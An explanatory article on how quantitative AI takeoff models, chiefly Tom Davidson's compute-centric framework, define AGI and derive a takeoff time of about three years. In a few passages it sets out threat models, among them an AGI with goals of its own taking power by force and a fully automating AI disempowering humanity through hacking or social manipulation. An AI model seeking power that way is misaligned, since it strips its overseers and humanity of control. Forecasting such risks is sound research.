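# How quantitative models of AI takeoff speed define AGI

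## What is AI takeoff speed, and why does a model of it need a definition of AGI?

AI takeoff speed is how long artificial intelligence takes to go from one stated level of capability or impact to a higher one. The lower level is usually the point at which AI can do part of the work that people do, and the higher level is the point at which it matches or far exceeds them. Philosophers and computer scientists debated takeoff speed for years in mostly qualitative terms. In the 2020s, some researchers began to build quantitative models, which simulate the growth of computing power, algorithms and research effort to calculate takeoff time.

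In most of these models, at least one end of the interval is at or near artificial general intelligence (AGI), which very roughly means AI with the full breadth of human mental ability. The term has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, lists eight, ranging from AI that can do most economically valuable work to AI that can automate its own research and development.

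A takeoff speed therefore means little unless the starting and ending levels of capability are defined. For instance, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a takeoff of 1.5 years, an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That period starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes that the lab keeps to its usual allocation of computing power and faces no regulation. If the period started at a later milestone, the same course of events would give a shorter takeoff.

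Tom Davidson published an influential takeoff model in 2023 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The full write-up, the *Takeoff speeds report*, explains why takeoff speed matters. A faster takeoff leaves less time to respond once there is clear evidence of danger. It also gives researchers less time to do safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Finally, progress has less time to spread around the world, which makes it more likely that one company or state gets far ahead.

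### Takeoff speed and timelines

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put the median date for full automation of coding at mid-2032. Lifland also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would follow within a year of full coding automation. This second forecast is about takeoff, and it could stay the same even if the date for coding automation moved by a decade.

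Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that the distinction explains much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. Many people who are not especially worried have come to expect AGI within a few years, but they also expect a very slow takeoff, in which AGI does not transform the world quickly.

Takeoff speed and the date of AGI affect each other. Davidson points out that if the difficulty of building AGI stays fixed, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later. In a fast takeoff, the partly capable systems that might have sped up research arrive only shortly before AGI, so they contribute little to its development.

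The words "fast" and "slow" are also confusing because many writers use "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, without sudden jumps. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff could well be quicker in calendar time. This is because AI contributes to AI development throughout a smooth takeoff, while in an abrupt one that help may come only near the end.

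### What AI could do and what it changes

Davidson separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows, for example from adding about $5 trillion a year to world output to causing a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, with economic growth perhaps ten times faster than before.

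Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff can happen at different speeds. Regulation, safety concerns and a shortage of physical equipment could limit the impact of very capable AI for decades, so a fast capabilities takeoff could produce a slow impact takeoff. Davidson also describes the reverse case, in which rules keep AI from having much economic effect until an AGI with goals of its own takes power by force and the impact arrives all at once.

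History offers only a rough guide to the size of the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector trailed by two to four decades. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months of launch. They add that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since they are predicting different things.

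Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by how fast physical technology advances once AI has automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI would first improve itself for some months with little effect on the physical world, and then deliver centuries' worth of technology in months or even days. Those who expect a slower takeoff think that AI cannot improve that quickly until machines have also taken over the physical work of producing AI, so the change would take years.

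Davidson thinks AI's impact is probably more important than its capabilities, but trusts forecasts of capabilities more. Forecasting impact requires getting the capabilities right and also making assumptions about regulation, equipment and the work of fitting AI into existing businesses. But no one can readily measure the collective capability of all AI systems, and Davidson concedes that such measures risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model".

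### Where to put the endpoints

The classic definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asks how long it would take to go from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the equation behind the discussion:

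rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expects effort to rise steeply after "crossover", the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its further progress. The guide's writer, who did not find the case for a fast takeoff convincing, observes that the equation is true by definition. It can't give a takeoff time in years until someone decides how to measure effort and resistance.

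Bostrom's endpoints are also hard to define precisely. Cotra calls both terms very slippery and notes that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. A weaker definition shortens the timeline to AGI, but it also lengthens the takeoff, because AI has further to go from there to the second endpoint.

Another option is to define the endpoints by economic growth, for example by counting the years from when world output grows at 5% a year to when it grows at 20% or 30% (Davidson mentions both figures, and admits that such endpoints are arbitrary). Paul Christiano's test also uses economic growth, comparing the lengths of successive doublings of world output. A great advantage of this approach is that statisticians already measure growth. But growth lags behind AI capabilities, and may speed up noticeably only long after AI has become dangerous.

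Davidson mainly measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This puts AGI near the end of takeoff, while Bostrom puts human-level AI at the beginning. Davidson starts earlier because he thinks people disagree more about the period before human-level AI, when AI falls short of people but already has a huge effect.

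Informed readers confuse these intervals. Sarma and colleagues first describe Davidson's takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is closer to Bostrom's interval, and later as the transition from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace human researchers. Cotra describes economic output as the central measure of the same model. Davidson's headline figure is not based on any of these.

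### Effective compute

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, used comparisons with the brain and other biological systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. It then projected when developers could afford that much computation, with a median estimate of about 2050. Later models such as Davidson's extend the method to cover AI that speeds up its own development.

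This is possible with a unit called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Better algorithms need fewer FLOP to reach the same result. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms does as much as ten did with 2020 algorithms, Davidson counts it as ten.

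The effective compute of a training run is the product of the money spent, the FLOP that each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. If a lab doubles its spending, buys chips that provide twice as many FLOP per dollar, and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, it has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 times as much effective compute, although it performs only four times as many physical operations.

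With this unit a modeler can treat the difference between two AI systems as a distance to cross. Davidson gives an illustration in which a weaker AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and AGI would take 10^36, a gap of six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Spending grows at 30% a year, and hardware and algorithms at 40% each. For quantities that multiply together, continuous growth rates add, so effective compute grows at 110% a year, which means that it roughly triples annually. The time to grow a millionfold is then

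ln(10^6) / 1.1 ≈ 12.6 years,

or about 13. Now suppose the starting level is a more capable system that needs 10^32 FLOP. The same growth crosses the remaining four orders of magnitude in a little over eight years. Nothing about the technology has changed, only the definition of where takeoff begins.

The unit depends on the strong assumption that some amount of computation would have been enough to build AGI with 2020 methods, and that every later advance in algorithms only reduces the amount needed. It cannot account for a new idea that lets AI do something no amount of 2020-style training could have produced. Davidson's model also does not include data as a separate input.

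### Two tools from economics

The growth rates in that illustration are fixed. In a full model they change because AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. Modelers use two tools from growth economics to estimate how much difference this makes.

One is a CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") model, which describes production from many tasks that cannot fully replace one another. The elasticity measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When tasks are poor substitutes, the slower ones become a bottleneck. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, AI that makes the coding ten times faster speeds up the whole project only about 1.8 times, and even instant coding could only double its speed. Davidson's model has the same feature at the scale of the economy, where unlimited cognitive labor would raise world output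 only about fourfold if machinery and technology stayed as they are.

The difference between AI that can do most cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them matters so much because any tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. People can move to those tasks, which eases the bottleneck but does not remove it. Once AI can do every cognitive task, the shortage of human thinking is no longer a limit, and only physical inputs such as chips and equipment remain scarce.

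The other tool, the semi-endogenous growth model, describes research in which new ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, a team of constant size that needs one year for the first doubling will need two years for the second and four for the third. To double efficiency every year, the team would have to double in size every year.

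A human workforce cannot do that for long. An AI workforce might, since better algorithms can increase the number or skill of its AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if research effort grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, and slows down if it does not. Research effort and difficulty are essentially Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance, but modelers can now try to estimate them from data on past research.

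### A threshold that a simulation can compute

A simulation runs these parts in a loop. At each step, it calculates effective compute from spending, chips and algorithms. It uses effective compute to calculate how much of the work AI can do, and from that how quickly chips and algorithms will improve before the next step. The definition of AGI, extended downward to weaker systems, determines when takeoff is counted as starting and ending. It also determines how much work AI takes over along the way, which affects the speed of takeoff.

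The modeler has to define AGI in quantities that the simulation contains. Davidson's model can give a date for AI that could readily add $10 trillion a year to world output or automate 30% of research and development. AI that is superhuman at persuasion or that understands its own situation may well matter more for safety, but no variable in the model represents either milestone. To date them, someone would first have to guess what level of automation they correspond to.

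A definition can be quite precise and still be of no use for this purpose. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results, and score an AI system on ten of them:

- general knowledge
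- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

"A Definition of AGI" (2025) scores AI models on ten cognitive abilities. Each counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. Stronger models have since come out.

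GPT-5's score of 57% is not the share of human work it can do. It got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, and there is no rule for converting such a profile into a number of jobs or research tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure does not directly predict automation. They also warn against relying on the total score, since a system that scored 90% but could not store new memories would still have a severe handicap.

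Their standard of comparison, the well-educated adult, also differs. Most well-educated adults cannot design a chip or run a machine-learning experiment, so a system could reach 100% and still leave much specialist work undone. A system with poor hearing might also automate AI research long before it qualified as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Both are much closer than their AGI to the thresholds that takeoff models use.

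## What counts as AGI in Davidson's compute-centric model?

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines AGI as AI that can "readily" perform 100% of cognitive tasks (in places, "virtually all") as well as a human professional. He measures how much work AI can do, rather than testing its mental abilities as Hendrycks and colleagues do. His definition therefore extends easily to weaker systems, such as AI that can readily perform 20% or 50% of cognitive tasks. Davidson uses several of the words in this definition in a special sense.

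### Which tasks count

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. That includes nearly all office work and much of what people do on site. In Davidson's example of a plumber, seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do next are all cognitive tasks. Only the physical part of the work, which requires a body, is excluded. An AI that could do all office work but could not direct a plumber's movements would therefore not be AGI in Davidson's sense.

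Tasks are also much smaller than jobs. Giving a presentation involves learning about the topic, planning the talk, writing it, checking it for errors and delivering it, and each of these has smaller steps, such as searching for articles. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses "task" to mean the smallest of these steps, so that AI can do a given task either completely or not at all.

Popular accounts sometimes miss this distinction. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the start of takeoff as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs. But AI that could do a fifth of the tasks in every job would also reach that milestone without being able to take over a single job completely. The summary published by Open Philanthropy cites 2018 research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks that machine learning could automate,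 but that it could fully automate few occupations.

### What "readily" means

AI can readily perform a task if organizations could profitably do the necessary engineering and reorganize their work around the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A task counts even if no organization has done this yet.

Suppose an AI writes good presentations, but only from a plan in a special format. If preparing the plan takes people as much effort as the AI saves them, the AI cannot readily perform the task. Davidson's test is therefore stricter than asking whether AI has the necessary mental ability. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) estimate that 40.2% of US working time, weighted by economic value, goes to tasks within the cognitive reach of current AI. They rate obstacles to deployment separately, so the share that passes Davidson's test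 could be a good deal lower.

The condition may also bring the different levels of automation closer together. Davidson imagines an economy with 100 small tasks, in which every larger piece of work requires 90 of them. Partial automation is so awkward that it isn't worthwhile until AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the small tasks one by one in random order, it will be of little use for a long time. Then, when it can do nearly all of the 100, it will partly automate almost every piece of work and fully automate it soon afterward. AI that can readily do 20% of the work would then be only slightly less capable than AGI, so the effective FLOP gap, the increase in effective compute between the two, would be smaller.

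### How tasks add up to a percentage

Some tasks matter more to the economy than others, so Davidson weights each one by its economic value in 2020. The weight depends on what people earned while doing it:

weight of a task = earnings for time spent on that task / earnings for all work

If people around the world earned $50 trillion in a year, and $500 billion of that was pay for the time they spent on email, email would have a weight of 1%. The *Takeoff speeds report* also defines the weight more exactly, based on how much world output would rise if people did 1% more of the task. The two definitions give the same weight if the economy allocates resources efficiently. For research and development, Davidson weights tasks by their effect on research output instead.

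Davidson fixes the weights to one year because automation changes what a task is worth. Work that machines can do in large quantities, such as producing food, tends to shrink as a share of the economy, while health care and education, which are harder to automate, tend to grow. If the weights were constantly updated, AI could take over one task after another, yet its percentage might barely rise, because each task would lose value once AI could do it cheaply.

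Davidson chose 2020 weights for convenience, and his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, use 2022 weights. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer proposed repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice of year matters. Machine translation, for instance, may look unimportant today because it has become so cheap and reliable.

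Davidson considers the objection that machines have already taken over more than 70% of the tasks people did in 1700, yet economic growth did not explode. He replies that the pace matters. In the growth models he has seen, automating 90% of tasks raises output per person more than tenfold, because everyone can work on the remaining 10% while machines keep up on the rest. That increase might mean growth of about 1% a year over 300 years, but it would mean more than 20% a year over ten. He also thinks that AI, unlike earlier machines, could eventually automate every task, leaving no human bottleneck.

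### One system or many

AGI in this sense can be a single system or a collection of narrow systems that together can do every task. Davidson tried not to take a strong position on which is more likely, but he thinks the mathematics fits a collection better. The simulation behind his report, the Full Takeoff Model, contains dozens of tasks, each with its own compute requirements for training an AI and for running it. A single general system would have to match people on some tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing power it needs for others. It might do this by using a smaller model for the easier tasks, but it would then be a collection of systems.

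In the model, AGI could therefore arrive before any single AI can do as wide a range of tasks as one person. But Davidson thinks that very soon after a collection of AIs can do everything people can, developers will be able to build a single system that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson says that AI could readily automate a task only when it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If an AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks, but the world had only enough computing power to run one copy, it could replace a few workers at most.

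The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email once it can produce more than a billion a day of similar quality. Earlier automation increases the AI output needed to automate later tasks. If people who no longer write emails spend the time coding instead, it will take more AIs to replace all the coders.

Davidson defines AGI by what AI can perform, so a single copy is enough. His main endpoint for takeoff is AI that could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks, which he also calls "100%-AI". This requires enough copies to replace the whole cognitive workforce, so his takeoff ends when AGI arrives or somewhat later.

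In most of his simulations the distinction makes less than a year's difference, because it takes far more computation to train an AI than to run a copy of it. His best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10^16 FLOP per second. A training run of that size spread over about four months would need chips capable of 10^29 FLOP per second. Once the training was over, the same chips could run

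10^29 / 10^16 = 10^13

copies, or ten trillion. The difference matters more if AGI turns out to be easy to train, since it might then arrive when the world had too few chips to run it in large numbers.

The word "could" also makes 100%-AI a milestone of capabilities takeoff, so it does not have to have replaced anyone.

### Why takeoff starts at 20%

Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thinks 5% would be too low, because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes such as driving. He rejects 50% because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. These arguments rule out the extremes, but they aren't reasons to prefer 20% to, say, 15% or 30%.

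The starting point is easier to picture in money. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to pay for human labor. If AI took over 20% of that labor, the value of its work would be

$100 trillion × 0.5 × 0.2 = $10 trillion a year.

This figure assumes that organizations use AI wherever it is profitable, and Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its summary that it is rough. It may be too high because some of the wages pay for physical work, or too low because AI would probably do more of each task than the people it replaced, and would also speed up investment and technological progress. By the same method, 1% of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. In 2023, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI could not yet readily automate even 1%.

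In his slides, Davidson responds to the complaint that takeoff's starting point is arbitrary by leaving it out. He instead shows how fast the world is changing at various times before AI can readily automate everything. In the median results, the doubling time of world output is 21.1 years a decade before that point, 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go, and 0.7 years with one to go. These figures show a steep acceleration, though the model probably overstates the growth rates because it ignores delays in putting AI to use.

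Davidson also measures takeoff in a way that does not depend on AGI. This measure is the number of years from when people and AI together produce twice the cognitive output that people would produce without new AI to when they produce ten times as much. These thresholds are no less arbitrary than 20% and 100%. The reviewer suggested starting takeoff at "wake-up" instead, the moment in the model when investors recognize AI's potential and spending begins to surge. Davidson's best guess puts wake-up at 6% of tasks. Readers would have one less concept to keep track of, but takeoff would begin much earlier and so last longer.

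### Weaknesses that Davidson concedes

Measuring what percentage of tasks AI can perform would be very hard. In principle, researchers would list each worker's tasks, note the pay for each one, and judge whether AI could do it with a limited amount of engineering. Davidson admits that this would involve many arbitrary decisions, and others have since had similar difficulties. Experts who rated AI on occupational tasks for the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* found the descriptions ambiguous, and the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) queried ChatGPT to estimate how much of each sector's work machines had automated.

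Davidson still thinks the percentage is the best way he knows to model steady progress from 2023's AI to AGI. He suggests that skeptics can think of it as an arbitrary scale of capability. But then 20% no longer corresponds to $10 trillion or any particular amount of work, so the starting point loses much of its meaning.

Another difficulty is that the economy keeps acquiring new tasks. AI that could do everything people did for pay in 2020 might not be able to do work that nobody had thought of yet. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson proposes treating such work as a new use for an existing task that AI cannot do, which makes that task more valuable. If AI makes new kinds of work possible, he counts them as extra output from tasks that AI has already taken over. Both solutions adjust how easily one task can substitute for another in the model, making substitution harder if the important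 new work is beyond AI and easier if AI can do it. Davidson likes these solutions, but he calls the fixed list of tasks misleading and says the objection makes the percentage seem less meaningful to him.

The percentage also excludes the cost of running AI. Davidson leaves this out because he expects AI to be cheaper than people by the time it can do their work. He estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At the time, an Nvidia A100 chip could perform about 10^14 and rented for $1 an hour, so enough chips to match a brain cost about $10 an hour. But heavy demand could raise the price of chips, and the first AI that can do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. Davidson grants that if so, it would be more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable than when AI can first do the work. Leaving out cost also fits poorly with the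 word "readily", since whether it pays to reorganize work around an AI depends partly on what the AI costs.

Finally, when a company automates one step of a process, it often standardizes the work, which makes the next step easier to automate. In the model, however, what AI can do depends only on the largest training run so far. Davidson thinks including this effect would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A sudden jump to automating 100% of tasks would be harder because AI would have no automated neighboring tasks to build on, while in a slow takeoff each wave of automation would make the next one easier. He doubts including it would change much, given how uncertain the computing requirements already are.

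### What the definition leaves out

Davidson's definition of AGI does not require physical labor, so AGI could arrive in a world with hardly any robots, where plumbers still fix pipes under an AI's direction. The Full Takeoff Model leaves out physical labor and divides work between cognitive tasks and tasks done by machinery and equipment. Davidson says a better model would include physical labor and a separate process by which robots take it over. The reviewer noted that the share of work assigned to equipment represents the limits of robotics, and wanted Davidson's report to explain this much earlier.

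The definition also does not require autonomy, in the sense of pursuing goals of its own. AGI would have to be able to make plans, because people are paid to make them, but an AI that planned only when asked could still qualify. Davidson points out that AI could greatly increase the world's cognitive output without making plans itself or understanding who holds power and how. Such AI might be much less dangerous than AI that does these things.

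Because the weights come from wages, an AI could also become extremely good at deceiving people and hardly raise its percentage if few people earned their living that way in 2020. Davidson still expects danger to rise with the percentage. He thinks that to threaten humanity's survival by seeking power, AI would have to master at least one broad field, such as AI research, hacking, social manipulation or military strategy. He guesses that an AI capable of this could also do more than 70% of all cognitive tasks, and that by 100% AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. But if a system that excelled at a few tasks and failed at most others could cause a catastrophe, the danger might come before takeoff had started by his measure. In that case, he says, his analysis of automation would be much less relevant.

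## How does that definition become a takeoff time of about three years?

Davidson calculates takeoff time as a distance divided by a speed:

takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap / growth of effective compute per year

Takeoff time is the gap in effective compute divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. The gap is the increase needed to go from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI, and the speed is measured in the world's largest training run. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the median gap is about 3.5 orders of magnitude and the speed is about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about three years. In an aggressive case, the gap is 1 order of magnitude and the speed is 2 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts six months. In a conservative case, the gap is 8 orders of magnitude and the speed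 is half an order of magnitude a year, so it lasts 16 years. All of Davidson's numbers are estimates from 2023, and some of the inputs have since grown much faster than he assumed.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson expects AGI to take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and his best guess for the 20% level is 10^32. The effective FLOP gap is then a factor of 10,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. He got the AGI figure by taking the Bio Anchors median for transformative AI, 10^35, and adding one order of magnitude because AGI is harder. He had no such source for the 20% level, so he estimated the gap from several kinds of evidence, all weak.

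The largest publicly known training run in July 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if AGI takes 10^36, the gap is at most about 11.5 orders of magnitude. (Open Philanthropy's summary gives 7.5, apparently by mistake.) Davidson also doubted that a run 300 times larger would produce AI that could do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to about 9.

Experience with scaling up language models suggests a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude. OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. After trying both models, Davidson guessed that it would take about two more improvements of that size to get from 20% of language tasks to all of them. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he also uses the researcher Lukas Finnveden's projections of how later GPT models would score on a range of language tests. The projected scores pass 90% on the easiest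 test with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute than on the hardest. Davidson reduces this to 3 because training methods had improved, then adds 2 because paid work is much more varied than language tests.

Games give a smaller figure. The best Go player in the world is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur on the Elo rating scale. Each doubling of the compute used to train the Go program AlphaGo added 300 to 700 points, so covering the human range would take four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. But this estimate is for a single game, and AGI has to cover the whole economy.

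The lowest estimates come from brains. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concludes that a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 points,

enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. He assumes that this covers the distance from less than 20% of tasks to all of them. If an AI model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is 2 orders of magnitude. It could be only 1, since people with larger brains don't get a longer childhood to learn in. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. A comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, gives a similar answer of 1 to 2.

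The difficulty of automating only part of a job, as in Davidson's imagined economy of 100 small tasks, also suggests a smaller gap, but training might widen it. Bio Anchors distinguishes tasks by their "horizon", which is roughly how long a model has to work on each example before it can learn from the result. If ten-second examples are enough to train AI for 20% of tasks but AGI needs examples that last a month, the difference in horizon alone adds about 5 orders of magnitude to the gap. Davidson gives this argument little weight unless AGI is very expensive to train, partly because he isn't sure that horizon length is a useful concept.

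Much of the disagreement between these estimates comes from how uneven AI's abilities are. The brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single quantity, so a slightly smarter system is slightly better at everything. But a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do. If AI can take over 20% of tasks while it is still far behind people at the rest, the gap is wide. What the 20% threshold measures therefore depends on which tasks AI learns first, and that can't be determined from the brain evidence.

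The simulation also needs a compute requirement for every other percentage of tasks. It derives these requirements from the gap, assuming that each additional order of magnitude of compute adds more tasks than the last. The step from 1% to 20% of tasks spans half as many orders of magnitude as the step from 20% to 100%, so in the best-guess case AI reaches 1% at 10^30 FLOP. Davidson suspects that the earlier step is at least as long as the later one, but he made it shorter because otherwise, if AGI were fairly easy to train, the model would imply that the AI of 2022 could already do much more than 1% of the world's cognitive work.

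### The "wake-up" in investment

How fast the world crosses the gap depends largely on spending on AI. Davidson expected that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, when yearly investment in AI was in the tens of billions. So he assumes that after wake-up, when governments, companies and investors see what AI is worth, spending will grow about as fast as the supply of chips and skilled people allows.

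The main text of Open Philanthropy's summary gives the trigger as 6% of cognitive tasks, but a footnote gives 3%. At roughly $500 billion a year for each 1% of tasks, AI would be worth $3 trillion a year at the 6% trigger and $1.5 trillion at the 3% trigger. With either figure, investment is already surging when takeoff starts at 20% of tasks. An earlier trigger could still change the takeoff time, because developers would have less room left for larger training runs when takeoff began.

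A single moment of awakening is a simplification. The model doesn't include investors who weigh costs against expected returns, and Davidson calls its assumptions about spending "hacky". He also worries that it leaves out a sudden jump in research budgets. For example, spending on chip research might double in a year once its value was clear, but in the model it only starts to grow faster.

### The speed of crossing

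After wake-up, these are Davidson's central estimates of growth before AI does any of the work:

| What grows | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|
| World spending on computing power | 22% a year |
| Share of the world's computing power in the largest training run | 75% a year, up to a limit |
| FLOP per dollar | about 25% a year at first, then faster |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31% a year |

The first two rows together determine spending on the largest run. For world spending, Davidson looked at how quickly manufacturers can expand when demand is very high. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had grown 14% to 29% a year. Munitions output in countries fighting the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year. But chips are much harder to make, and a new chip factory takes two to five years to build.

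The share of computing power can rise much faster, but not for long. A realistic ceiling, in Davidson's view, is about 10% of what all the world's chips could compute in a year, which a developer might reach by using 30% of them for four months. In 2022 the largest run was 3 to 4 orders of magnitude below that ceiling, and he expected the remaining room to shrink to 1 or 2 by 2030. (A growth rate of 75% roughly doubles the share each year. The summary describes the growth as a tripling, which would take a rate of 110%.)

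For chips and algorithms, the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how much progress each increase in research has brought in the past. From 2006 to 2022, cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by 5.4% a year, while the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips grew by 28%, or 5.2 times as fast. Davidson guesses that annual research spending will grow by 17% after wake-up. If the cumulative total grew that fast too, FLOP per dollar would grow by

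5.2 × 17% ≈ 88% a year.

But the total includes decades of earlier research, so it responds slowly, and its growth rate takes about eight years to pass even 10%.

The data on algorithms are much worse. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to reach a given score in image recognition halved every 16 months, which means efficiency had a growth rate of 52% a year. Research effort in the field was growing by about 20% a year, so efficiency grew about 2.5 times as fast as effort. Davidson halves this ratio to 1.25 because he expects researchers to make faster progress on a benchmark they can test against constantly than on a system no one has built. If effort grows by 25% a year after wake-up, efficiency grows by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31% a year.

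The four rates add up to 153% a year, so effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. This falls to about 0.4 once the largest run reaches its maximum share of the world's computing power. Both rates are slower than in the recent past. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* estimates that effective compute in the largest runs had grown by about 1 order of magnitude a year over the previous decade, with 0.4 of that from algorithms. The 31% rate for algorithms used here is only 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms for AGI improve as quickly as algorithms for benchmarks, takeoff would be faster than these numbers imply.

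### From eight years to three

At these speeds, the best-guess gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes about eight years to cross. Developers cover 1 order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips, and they cover the other 3 at a rate of 0.4 a year. A gap of 2 would take two or three years, since the rising share would cover half of it. In an extreme case, one company might buy most of a year's output from TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and train a model 100 times larger than any before it.

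This simple calculation leaves out any help from AI itself. Davidson compares it to a world in which companies build ever better AI and use it only for demonstrations.

The Full Takeoff Model replaces the fixed speeds with a simulation of the world economy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a public version in which anyone can change the inputs. (Epoch AI, a research group, also wrote the code and ran the simulations.) At each step, the model divides people, equipment and computing power between three activities: producing ordinary goods and services, improving chips, and improving algorithms. It also includes several things that slow progress down:

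- New chip designs take time to reach production, and then make up only part of the world's stock of chips.
- Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts.
- Improvements become harder to find as chips and algorithms approach their physical limits.

If AI still contributes nothing, these complications lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. A table in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years for what appears to be the same case.

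When the model lets AI take over tasks as it learns them, takeoff falls to about five years. Partly automated research improves chips and algorithms faster, and a larger economy can pay for larger training runs. Davidson offers a small piece of mathematics to show why the effect is so large. Let x fall from 1 to 0 as AI goes from doing no tasks to doing all of them, so that takeoff is the stretch from 0.8 to 0. At a constant speed of 1, this takes 0.8 units of time. If AI's help raises the speed to 1/x, it takes

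0.8² / 2 = 0.32 units,

which is 2.5 times faster. The simulations give about the same ratio overall, but with a lot of variation. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI's help shortens an aggressive scenario from 0.9 years to 0.4, and a conservative one from 46.5 years to 27.

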